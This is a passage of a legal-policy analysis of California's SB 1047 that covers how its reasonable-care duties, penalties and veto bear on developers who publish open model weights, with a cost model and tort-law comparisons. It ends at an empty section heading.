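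The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process). According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer who released weights would therefore have been responsible for changes that took very little training data to make.

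The final wording may not have covered such cheap changes. The duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but a fine-tuned copy counted as one only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million would qualify. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $200 to remove its safeguards.

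This looks like a drafting mistake. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A lawyer advising a publisher could not safely have relied on the gap, because the bill directed courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. The state could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm, whatever the altered copy's status.

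The duties were all directed at "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
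- other harms of comparable gravity.

Three exclusions narrowed this list. The first excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that the bill said "ordinary person" so that it would still cover expert work, such as piecing together a weapon from obscure virology papers. The second excluded harm done by the model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. The third excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. In their summary, the sponsors expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

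A publisher of open weights could have relied on the first exclusion if anyone could already get the same information from a smaller model outside the bill. It could not have done so if the only other source was a rival's covered model, because the exclusion applied only to sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The publisher would then have had to argue under the third exclusion that its own release made no difference. If two companies had published equally dangerous models in the same month, each could have cited the other's release to make this argument, and the bill did not settle whether either would succeed.

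### Duties before training and before release

Section 22603(a) would have required a developer, before training began, to have security against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. A company that intended to publish weights therefore had to plan for what others might do with them before it had a model to test. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and let the state's Attorney General see the full one.

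Section 22603(b) would have required a developer to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harmful actions back to the model. These duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

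Some of these duties stopped at the copies a developer controlled, while others followed the weights wherever they went:

| Duty | Copies it reached |
|---|---|
| Security against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controls |
| Ability to shut the model down | Those the developer controls |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | Those the developer controls |
| Testing for the risk of critical harm | All, including modified copies |
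| Safeguards against critical harm | All, including modified copies |
| Making harmful actions traceable to the model | All, including modified copies |
| No release at unreasonable risk | All, including modified copies |

The limit on the shutdown duty was a concession to open-weight developers. The April version defined a "full shutdown" as stopping every copy in the possession of "a person", which a publisher could have read as everyone who had downloaded the weights. The final version required the developer to be able to stop only its own training runs and the copies under its control. The Assembly committee assured people who download open models that the models would not contain a kill switch.

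The duties in the lower half of the table would have been harder for a publisher to meet. A host could have met the safeguard duty partly through monitoring and later fixes. A publisher would have needed safeguards that still worked on other people's computers, or evidence that the model was not dangerous enough to need them. Tracing would also have been harder, although the words "to the extent reasonably possible" offered some protection.

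Section 22603(c) then banned release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier drafts required the developer only to "refrain" from release, but the committee removed that word because it might have meant only trying not to release the model. The final ban does not refer to care, so a developer that tested diligently but missed a danger could have argued that it took reasonable care and might still have broken the ban if a court thought the remaining risk too high. Negligence law usually treats reasonable care and unreasonable risk as nearly the same question, since an unreasonable risk is one that a reasonable person would not take. The bill did not specify whether a court should judge the risk by what the developer could have known or by what was discovered later.

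The ban also applied to hosted models, so the bill still covered a company that kept its weights private. But that company would have found it easier to show that its model's risk was reasonable, because it could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside auditor to examine its compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement for as long as the model remained available to the public, and the developer would have had to keep its test records for that period plus five years. A developer hosting its own model could have ended these obligations by retiring it, but they might have had no clear end for a developer that released the weights.

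### How a court would have judged reasonable care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had carried the protocol out;
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of "comparably powerful models";
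4. the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

A company would have had the most control over the second of these, the protocol, because it would have written it itself. If it wrote the protocol in terms an auditor could check, it could then have shown that it did what it promised. This would have turned part of a vague standard into something like a rule the company set for itself. It might also have discouraged ambitious promises, because a company that ran nine tests would have given the state proof of a lapse if it had promised ten, but not if it had promised eight.

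The comparison with other developers mattered most for open weights. It covered models of similar power and did not mention how companies released them, so on an ordinary reading it would have included hosted models. Hosted models might have supplied most of the comparisons for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer releasing weights could not have promised the monitoring and later corrections that a host can, so its protocol would have looked weaker on both.

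A lawyer for a developer that released its weights would have had two answers. First, reasonable care depends on the defendant's situation, and deciding to release weights changes that situation. A court could then have compared the developer's pre-release testing with that of other companies, and an open-weight developer might do as well or better. Second, the list was not conclusive, so the court could have heavily discounted precautions that no developer releasing weights can take.

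The state could have replied that the choice to publish was part of the conduct being judged. If every comparable developer kept its weights private because of the danger, a company that published its own would have had to explain why it took a risk the others avoided. Its best explanation would often have been the value of the release to researchers, small firms and other outsiders. None of the four considerations mentions that value. A court could still have considered it, but the omission left open the problem Perry identified, that benefits to third parties may not count.

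### Penalties, damages and licence terms

Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill for breach of these duties. A court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. Since a covered base model costs more than $100 million in computing power, the maximum penalties would have been more than $10 million and $30 million respectively. Earlier drafts had based the percentages on the total cost of developing the model, excluding labour, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described in April.

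These penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the final text, a violation that caused bodily injury, property damage or theft was enough, though thezvi read the bill as allowing fines only where a violation led to critical harm. If a developer had skipped required tests and someone had used its model to steal $2 million, the state could have sought a penalty by proving that skipping the tests led to the theft.

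The Attorney General could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages on top of compensation. A first penalty of $10 million would have been only 2% of the harm from a $500 million disaster, so damages would have been the larger threat. The bill did not specify whether the damages would be full or incremental, so it was unclear how strong an incentive developers would have had to add a safety margin.

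Even under incremental damages, the percentage penalty could have given a developer some reason to leave a margin, because a court could impose it for a narrow breach. The bill also would not have changed victims' ability to bring ordinary negligence claims. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability, a court could have disregarded the arrangement and made the affiliated companies pay.

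A court could have granted an injunction before any harm occurred. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Publishing dangerous weights fits that description better than most conduct, so an injunction would have been most useful to the state in the days before a release. After a release, it could have stopped only the developer's own distribution of the weights.

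Finally, the bill would have voided any contract term waiving liability for a violation, or shifting it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Licences for open software commonly provide it "as is" and disclaim liability. Such a disclaimer would not have protected the publisher from liability under the bill, though it could still have worked against other claims, such as a complaint that the model gave poor answers. A clause requiring users to reimburse the publisher for liability under the bill would also have failed.

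Losing liability disclaimers may have mattered less to publishers than it sounds, because the victim of a cyberattack has usually never accepted the model's licence and so would not be bound by it. The provision would have mattered more for businesses that build on a model, because the publisher could not have used the licence to shift its legal risk to them. A licence term that forbids users to build weapons would probably have remained valid, since it neither waives nor shifts liability, although it does little to stop a criminal.

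### How much uncertainty the bill would have removed

The sponsors said in their summary that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law and that SB 1047 would make the duty clearer. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition called the amended text vague. Both were partly right, because the bill defined some things precisely but did not address others.

SB 1047 was clearest about who had to comply. A university that trained a $5 million model could be certain that the bill did not apply to it. A covered developer would also have known which documents to produce, when to produce them, and which kinds of harm counted, all of which it would have had to infer under ordinary negligence law.

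By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency would also have had to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under section 22603. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve the guidance. Over several years, guidance on how to test a model against malicious fine-tuning could have answered the question that most worried publishers of weights.

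But developers had only to "consider" the guidance, and the sponsors' summary called it voluntary. A company that followed it fully would have had good evidence of reasonable care but could still have lost in court. Penalties could apply to harm that occurred from 1 January 2026, a year before the first guidance was due. By August, the bill had also lost two provisions from earlier drafts that might have helped: the protection for honest mistakes and a plan for the new regulator to propose model jury instructions.

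SB 1047 would have left the central question, whether a release posed an unreasonable risk, for a court to answer afterwards. The final text does not define "unreasonable risk", "materially enable" or "mass casualties", and it gives no probability of disaster that a developer could treat as acceptable. Suppose a developer's tests suggested a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone would use the published weights to cause a critical harm. The bill would have given the developer a detailed procedure for producing and recording that estimate, but the developer still would not have known whether it could publish.

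In terms of the economic model, the bill would probably have narrowed the range of standards a court might apply, though nobody can say by how much. It would also have made enforcement more likely. Test records, audits, whistleblower protections and the duty to make harm traceable would have made a breach easier to discover and prove, and the Attorney General could have sued where scattered victims would not. In the worked example, as enforcement of a vague standard grows stronger, it first corrects undercompliance and then causes overcompliance.

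### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the threshold. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

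Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. He accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, and he called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

His second objection is hard to apply to open weights. A developer that hosts its model can know whether a hospital or a power company is using it, and can apply stricter controls there. A developer that publishes the weights doesn't know at release where the model will be used, so a law based on the setting of use would have to place most of its duties on the people who deploy the model.

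Newsom's veto message mentions neither open-weight release nor the reasonable-care standard, so it is not evidence that he thought the duty too vague. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced a different bill the following year.

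## The case that vague liability would stop worthwhile open releases

People who build, fund and use open models objected to SB 1047 all summer. They argued that a developer who cannot tell what a court will later demand will choose the release that is easiest to defend, and that this will seldom mean publishing the weights. Researchers, small firms and programmers who build on other people's models would then bear most of the loss.

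### The critics and the drafts they read

Critics of SB 1047 often wrote about different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions, and "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" only in the ninth, dated 19 August.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance". The firm complained that the bill's definition of that term did not specify how much assurance would be enough. It accepted that courts might settle the meaning over time, but it expected developers to hold back until then, during the years when their work would matter most.

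The firm also objected that a senior officer would have to describe, under penalty of perjury, a model's possible critical harms and the risk that the company's precautions would fail. An officer who left out some unlikely disaster might fear a criminal charge, so lawyers would advise listing every risk they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. The firm's main objection on openness was to a planned advisory committee for open-source AI. It predicted that the committee's guidelines could only add to the duties of open developers, and that courts would treat even voluntary guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable.

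Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all develop or distribute open software or models, wrote about the same draft six days later. They asked the legislature to define reasonable assurance more precisely and doubted that anyone could responsibly certify how other people would use a general-purpose tool. They observed that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

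The computer scientist Andrew Ng attacked the bill's "hazardous capability" test in the 5 June issue of the newsletter The Batch (2024), shortly before legislators removed it. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) addressed a later draft, which still contained the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. He imagined a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable at the time. A few years later, when opinions about AI have shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. The case would have been civil, so Ng overstates the danger when he refers to prosecution and conviction, but the problem of hindsight is the same in a civil trial.

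He was less fair about what the draft required. He quoted a duty to protect "all covered model derivatives" from misuse and unsafe modification, but left out the words "controlled by the developer", which followed in the text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June. With those words, the duty would not include copies that other people had downloaded, though a separate duty to prevent critical harm did cover them.

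The August amendments did not persuade these critics. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to the governor, still warned of serious harm to open-source AI.

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy researcher Dean Ball explained why the amended bill disappointed him. He had liked Anthropic's proposals, which he read as making a company's safety plan the main test of liability. On that reading, a developer whose model caused a critical harm would be liable if its plan was weaker than those of its peers. The amended bill made the plan only one of several things a court could consider. He feared that this would amount to strict liability, with developers paying for harm however careful they had been, and that open developers would suffer most.

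### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

Brooks (2024) made the most sweeping claim, writing in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody, even after spending $10 million on modifying a model, could misuse it to cause $500 million of losses. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. His article, dated 23 August, counted nine rounds of amendments, so he was probably working from the 19 August text, which already required reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

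The final text contains no such guarantee. It requires developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". A developer whose model had contributed to a $500 million disaster could have defended itself by showing that a reasonable developer would have released the model with the same safeguards. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter essay supporting the bill, also points out that developers did not have to take every conceivable precaution. The provision closest to a guarantee banned release only when the risk was unreasonable, so it still permitted some risk.

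Brooks also omitted that the duty to trace harmful actions back to a model applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". And $500 million of economic loss counted as a critical harm only if it was caused in one of the ways the bill listed.

The word "guarantee" fits the bill's spring drafts a little better. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used it about the early exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Legislators removed that exemption in June, but even before then it was optional, and developers only had to exclude such capabilities "reasonably".

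Another of Brooks's arguments is stronger. He called terms such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" hazy, noted that a jury would decide what they meant only at trial, and predicted that few developers, if any, would release open models. A cautious company may want a guarantee even if the law does not demand one. In the worked example, a developer that wants to be certain of winning in court has to spend $13 million on care. If the last few million dollars would pay for precautions that only a company hosting the model can take, a developer that publishes its weights cannot be certain of winning however much it spends, and its only safe choice is not to publish them.

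### Why open releases might be more exposed

Every developer would face the same doubt about the standard, but some features of open release make that doubt a bigger problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards. A publisher may therefore be unable to show that a safeguard was still working when the harm occurred. Making safeguards harder to remove may also make the model perform worse, and Ball's August essay complained that the bill gave no guidance on how much performance a developer had to give up.

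Ng's worry about hindsight is also more serious for publishers, because they cannot recall a release. Brooks noted that people had downloaded Meta's open model Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month. A host that learns of a new kind of attack can change its safeguards that day and later show a jury that it did. A publisher's old version stays in use, and a jury may judge the publisher years later by what has been learned since the release.

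Ball also argues that a developer can always put more controls on a hosted model than on an open one, so a plaintiff can always name a precaution that the open model's developer failed to take. He concludes that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably amount to strict liability for open models.

Releasing a model openly would not always be negligent. Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent only if the harm it would have prevented outweighs the burden of taking it. If a model cannot help anyone do serious damage, a host's extra controls prevent almost nothing, and omitting them is not careless. If the model is dangerous, its publisher would face something close to strict liability only if courts ignored what outside users lose when a model is hosted and treated a host's precautions as the standard of care, a reading that SB 1047 left room for.

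Ball also doubts that courts would clear up the uncertainty quickly. Most tort claims end in settlement or dismissal, so few produce a precedent, and those that do may depend on unusual facts. He thinks the usual rule against liability for unforeseeable harm gives little protection for a general-purpose technology, because people can foreseeably use intelligence for almost anything. He points out that a telephone company does not pay when a customer uses its network for fraud. These arguments also apply to hosted models, but a host can respond by adding controls.

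### The argument in numbers

Suppose a host can take any level of care, while a publisher of weights can take at most $9 million of care, because users could remove any safeguards beyond that. As before, the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 million and $13 million, and enforcement is certain. Assume for now that both forms of release cause the same expected harm at the same level of care.

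The publisher spends the full $9 million. It then has an even chance of being in breach and paying for $10 million of expected harm, so its expected cost is

9 + 0.5 × 10 = $14 million.

A host spends $12.23 million on care, and its expected cost is $12.96 million. The developer therefore keeps the weights private unless openness is worth more than $1.04 million to it, perhaps because more people would adopt the model or improve it for free.

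For society, though, the open release costs less. Care and harm together cost $19 million for the open release and $19.79 million for the hosted one, because the host overcomplies. If openness is worth $0.5 million to the developer and $10 million to everyone else, publishing the weights would leave society $11.29 million better off than hosting, but the developer would still choose to host.

The size of the penalty on openness depends on the law and its enforcement:

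| Legal standard and enforcement chance (q) | Publisher's cost ($ million) | Host's cost ($ million) | Extra cost of openness ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 13, q = 1 | 14.00 | 12.96 | 1.04 |
| 7 to 15, q = 1 | 16.50 | 14.78 | 1.72 |
| exactly 12, q = 1 | 19.00 | 12.00 | 7.00 |
| exactly 9, q = 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 5 to 13, q = 0.8 | 13.00 | 12.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 to 13, q = 0.5 | 11.46 | 11.46 | 0 |

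Ng's fear corresponds to the second row, where hindsight leads juries to expect $2 million more care than they otherwise would. Both developers pay more, but only the host can respond by taking more care.

The third row represents the outcome Ball fears, in which the court bases its standard on a host's precautions and requires $12 million of care from everyone. This law is not vague, but it is the worst of the six for openness. The publisher is certain to breach it and pays for all the harm, as it would under strict liability, while a host that complies pays for none of the $7.69 million of expected harm that remains.

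So a clear standard removes the penalty on openness only if an open developer can meet it, as in the fourth row, where the standard is $9 million. Both forms of release then cost the developer the same, and a small private benefit from openness is enough to make it publish. An open developer is better off with an uncertain standard it has an even chance of meeting than with a clear one it can never meet.

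### What the result depends on

If the chance of enforcement is 0.5, the host in the example wants to spend only $8.35 million on care. The publisher can spend that much too, so the $9 million limit makes no difference and the gap disappears. This vague standard penalizes openness only when the chance of enforcement is above about 0.57.

The chance of being held liable may also differ between hosting a model and publishing it, because a host's records make misuse easier to trace. If a host is certain to be held liable and a publisher has less than about a 79% chance, publishing costs less. The law then encourages open release, but for the bad reason that victims are less likely to be paid.

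The penalty also depends on courts awarding full damages. Under incremental damages, the developer in the example spends $7.38 million even when enforcement is certain, which is again within a publisher's reach. Incremental damages would protect the developer much less if a court decided that publishing was itself the breach, because they would then include all the harm that hosting would have prevented.

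Defenders of hosted access would reject the assumption of equal harm. Bengio (2024), writing in *Fortune* in support of SB 1047, called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but denied that it was always good. If an open model with $9 million of care causes 20% more harm than a hosted one, the open release costs society $21 million, compared with $19.79 million for hosting. Hosting becomes cheaper once the extra harm exceeds about 8%. Open release could still be worthwhile if its benefits made up the difference.

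Unequal harm also weakens the case for the clear standard. If the law requires $9 million of care from everyone, both forms of release still cost the developer $9 million, although the open one now causes $2 million more harm. The developer has no legal reason to take that extra harm into account. The vague standard gives it too much reason to do so. The developer will publish only if openness is worth at least $2.04 million to it, even though a benefit of $1.21 million to everyone combined would justify publishing.

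The $9 million limit also helps the critics' case, because it equals the best level of care. If a publisher could reach only $6 million of care, the open release would cost society $20.29 million even if the harm were equal.

In his 2025 paper, Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but added that this might not be true of later models. In his August 2024 essay, he wrote that if open release did become too dangerous, something like SB 1047 would be among the mildest responses. He objected that nobody had yet shown that it was too dangerous.

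Ball also argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. If so, the same managers may not withhold a model for fear of being sued over a catastrophe, which counts against the critics. Smaller and more familiar lawsuits could still discourage releases, but most of SB 1047's duties concerned critical harms.

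### Which developers are most exposed

Andreessen Horowitz said that start-ups would often exceed the bill's $100 million threshold. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, which does not show that they had spent that much on training a single model. Still, a start-up just over the threshold would have been in a difficult position. The firm noted that even well-funded AI companies spend most of their money on computing power and have little left for lawyers. Fear of bankruptcy could also make a start-up more cautious than a large company.

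Ng worried that open-source teams with no revenue could not pay for the auditors and lawyers they would need. A nonprofit might value openness enough to accept higher legal costs, but it would have no sales revenue to pay damages if it lost in court. However, some small developers might take too little care because they have few assets to lose.

The officers who sign a company's statements also face personal risk. After August they no longer faced the bill's perjury penalty, but Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The final bill also required the officer to assess each year whether the company's protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm. Ball called this a compulsory letter admitting that open models are less secure than closed ones, and expected opponents to use it against the developers. An officer who must sign such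 a letter every year, and gains little personally from openness, has a reason to argue for hosting the model instead of releasing it openly.

Large companies can absorb losses that would ruin a start-up, but they attract more claims. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. Someone harmed by it would find Anthropic by far the easiest to sue, whoever was most to blame. A large company that publishes weights would be a similar target. Accountable AI replied to the critics that regulation would not frighten the big laboratories out of such an important race. They probably would keep developing AI, but they could do so without publishing their weights.

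In August 2024, no one who had published a model had reached the bill's thresholds. A critic quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) said that no openly available model had yet used 10^26 operations, and accused the bill of freezing open-source AI at its 2024 level. Universities and small firms had more to lose as users of large open models than as developers. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a published letter that the bill would push makers of highly capable systems towards closed development.

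Developers too small to be covered by SB 1047 would still have faced uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. Ball observes that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software partly because it is hard to say what care a software developer owes.

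## The case that reasonable care is a workable duty already in force

People injured through a published model can already sue its developer for negligence, because Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left the common law as it was. The bill's supporters and several tort scholars therefore argue that critics should have compared it with existing negligence law, not with a world in which developers face no liability. Vague wording, judgments made in hindsight and unpredictable juries are features of tort law in general, and hospitals and railways have operated under it for generations.

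### The bill compared with existing law

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that the think tank Brookings published two days before the veto, argues that because developers already owed reasonable care, the bill would mostly have clarified what that duty meant for the largest models.

The commentary also disputes several claims by opponents. Some said that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but even the "reasonable assurance" drafts did not demand certainty. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but perjury in California requires a statement the speaker knows to be false. Others said that the bill would burden small firms and academics, but nearly all of them would have fallen below its cost thresholds.

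Brookings is less certain about the fourth claim. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had said that requiring developers to be able to shut their models down would kill open-source AI. The June draft limited this duty to copies under the developer's control in its wording on derivatives, but not in its wording on "a covered model". Li's reading was therefore possible until the August amendments added the missing limit.

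Brookings concedes that the bill could have made open release harder. A jury might decide that a developer who published a model with dangerous capabilities had failed to take reasonable care, especially since a determined user could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it could reach the same verdict under existing law. Brookings concludes that the bill's effect on open release matters only to the extent that tort law does not already impose a similar standard. This is a good answer to critics who objected only to the words "reasonable care", but a weaker one to those who worried about who would enforce the duty and what a court could order.

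### What Anthropic welcomed and what it doubted

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but was not certain. One benefit was a clearer standard of care. Companies that build general-purpose models might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others, and their liability would depend partly on the quality of their safety protocols.

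Anthropic preferred this to detailed rules because researchers were still working out the best safety practices. A company that might have to defend its protocol in court has a reason to find out which precautions work. The letter suggested that more prescriptive rules could make sense once practices had settled, perhaps in two or three years.

The ambiguity that still worried Anthropic concerned audits far more than jury trials. Auditors would have had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its references to reasonable care, under binding requirements from the Government Operations Agency. They would have applied that phrase to companies that might have harmed nobody, whereas a jury applies it to a particular injury. Anthropic thought the wording left room for needless enforcement, though it did not expect any. It also worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction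 to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. Brookings missed this power when it wrote that the state could sue only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent.

The letter is good evidence that a leading developer thought it could operate under the standard. It is weaker evidence about developers that publish their model weights, because it does not discuss them and Anthropic hosts its leading models rather than releasing the weights.

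### Whether openness changes the duty

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that a developer that gives its model away should not owe less care than one that sells access. He traces the idea of an exemption for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine under which American courts once shielded charities from negligence claims. A patient injured by a careless nurse suffers just as much in a charity hospital as in a commercial one. Choi accepts that people who donate code or models to the public may have generous motives and do much good, but he denies that this removes the ordinary reasons for requiring due care.

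*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software to contaminated donations of food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's charity makes no difference to liability, and legislatures have given donors only limited protection. By this analogy, developers who want special treatment for open models should ask a legislature for it and not expect complete immunity.

The analogy is a strong argument that open developers owe some duty, but it is less useful to a developer that accepts the duty and wants to know how to satisfy it. A food bank can follow well-established advice on refrigeration and expiry dates, while publishers of powerful models have much less guidance. Many of these publishers are also not charities, since a company may publish weights to attract customers for something else it sells.

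That commercial motive can affect which branch of tort law applies. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers a teenager who downloads an open model that encourages self-harm because the developer did not test properly for this behaviour. The family might sue under product liability law, which makes commercial suppliers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Even if it does, the family would probably need to show that the developer released the model for commercial advantage, because product liability almost certainly would not apply otherwise.

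Negligence would apply to both commercial and non-commercial releases, unless a court made an exception on policy grounds. Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could make the wrong people liable. Product liability normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective open model might become liable along with the model's developer.

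Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it can consider benefits to outsiders. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet. Making the developer pay simply because its model was useful to a thief would discourage it from teaching everyone else well. He also expects models with strong hacking skills to become common. Releasing another might then help defenders more than attackers, and a court applying negligence could weigh that benefit.

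Ramakrishnan's view conflicts less than it seems to with Perry's argument that the traditional test of negligence leaves out benefits to third parties. Ramakrishnan relies heavily on the judge's decision about duty, and California courts do consider the consequences for the community when making that decision. Judges have used this step to protect ordinary commerce, ruling, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But the Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax owed a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A judge in a case about published weights would have to decide whether the release was more like selling a car or holding anthrax, and that could depend on what the model could do.

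Ramakrishnan rejects the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse, and cites Ng as holding that only specific applications of a model should create liability. But he admits that even negligence could deter useful releases, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims before they reach a jury. His defence of negligence therefore depends on judges being willing to screen claims, since much of the protection he describes would disappear if they routinely sent claims about published weights to juries.

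### How custom and published standards give the duty content

What careful developers do helps define reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts usually treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards or customs as strong evidence of negligence. Violating a statute meant to prevent the same kind of injury can be even stronger evidence, and sometimes establishes breach on its own.

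Voluntary standards can therefore have legal effects. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework already has some legal weight for this reason. Company frameworks can have the same effect. Ramakrishnan notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require frontier developers to disclose their protocols for serious misuse, which gives courts more protocols to compare. A company's lawyers can also tell its managers that matching other firms' best practice will give them some protection in court.

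That protection is incomplete, as *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows. In March 1928, a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. Other tugs had received weather reports by radio and taken shelter, but the two tugs pulling these barges had no working receivers. Few owners in the trade supplied them. Learned Hand, who later wrote the opinion about the *Anna C*, still held the tugs' owner liable because a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. He accepted that common practice is good evidence of what is prudent, but held that courts must make the final decision because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt useful equipment.

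By the same reasoning, a court could require a cheap and effective test of open models even if most publishers skipped it. If a user can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars, the developer can do the same before release and see what the altered model will do. A court would find it harder to blame a publisher for lacking safeguards that nobody can remove. Hand required a device that tug owners could already buy, whereas researchers are still working on such safeguards and, Ramakrishnan writes, have not yet succeeded.

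It is less clear which developers' customs a court would look to. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that the emerging customs come mainly from companies that keep their weights private, and that courts, agencies and legislators disagree widely about what care is reasonable. Some guidance does address open models, including the framework Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. If several publishers adopted something similar, a defendant could offer it as evidence of how careful open developers behave.

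Choi shares some of this doubt in his 2024 essay. The institute's framework lists broad aims such as safety and fairness but leaves thresholds to human judgement, and the institute acknowledges that experts disagree on how to measure many of the risks. Choi adds that a reasonableness test works badly when practitioners are deeply divided, and that efforts to define reasonable software development have failed for years. He is more hopeful about AI because there are relatively few commercial developers and they use similar methods.

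He also suggests a different test, borrowed from medicine. A doctor who follows an accepted minority school of practice meets the standard of care even if most doctors disagree with it. Under this test, a developer that followed an established procedure for releasing weights could win even if every host thought the release unwise. But the profession would largely set its own standard, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. The test would help publishers only if experts would testify that their procedure was an accepted practice and not just one company's choice.

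### What courts have decided about AI developers

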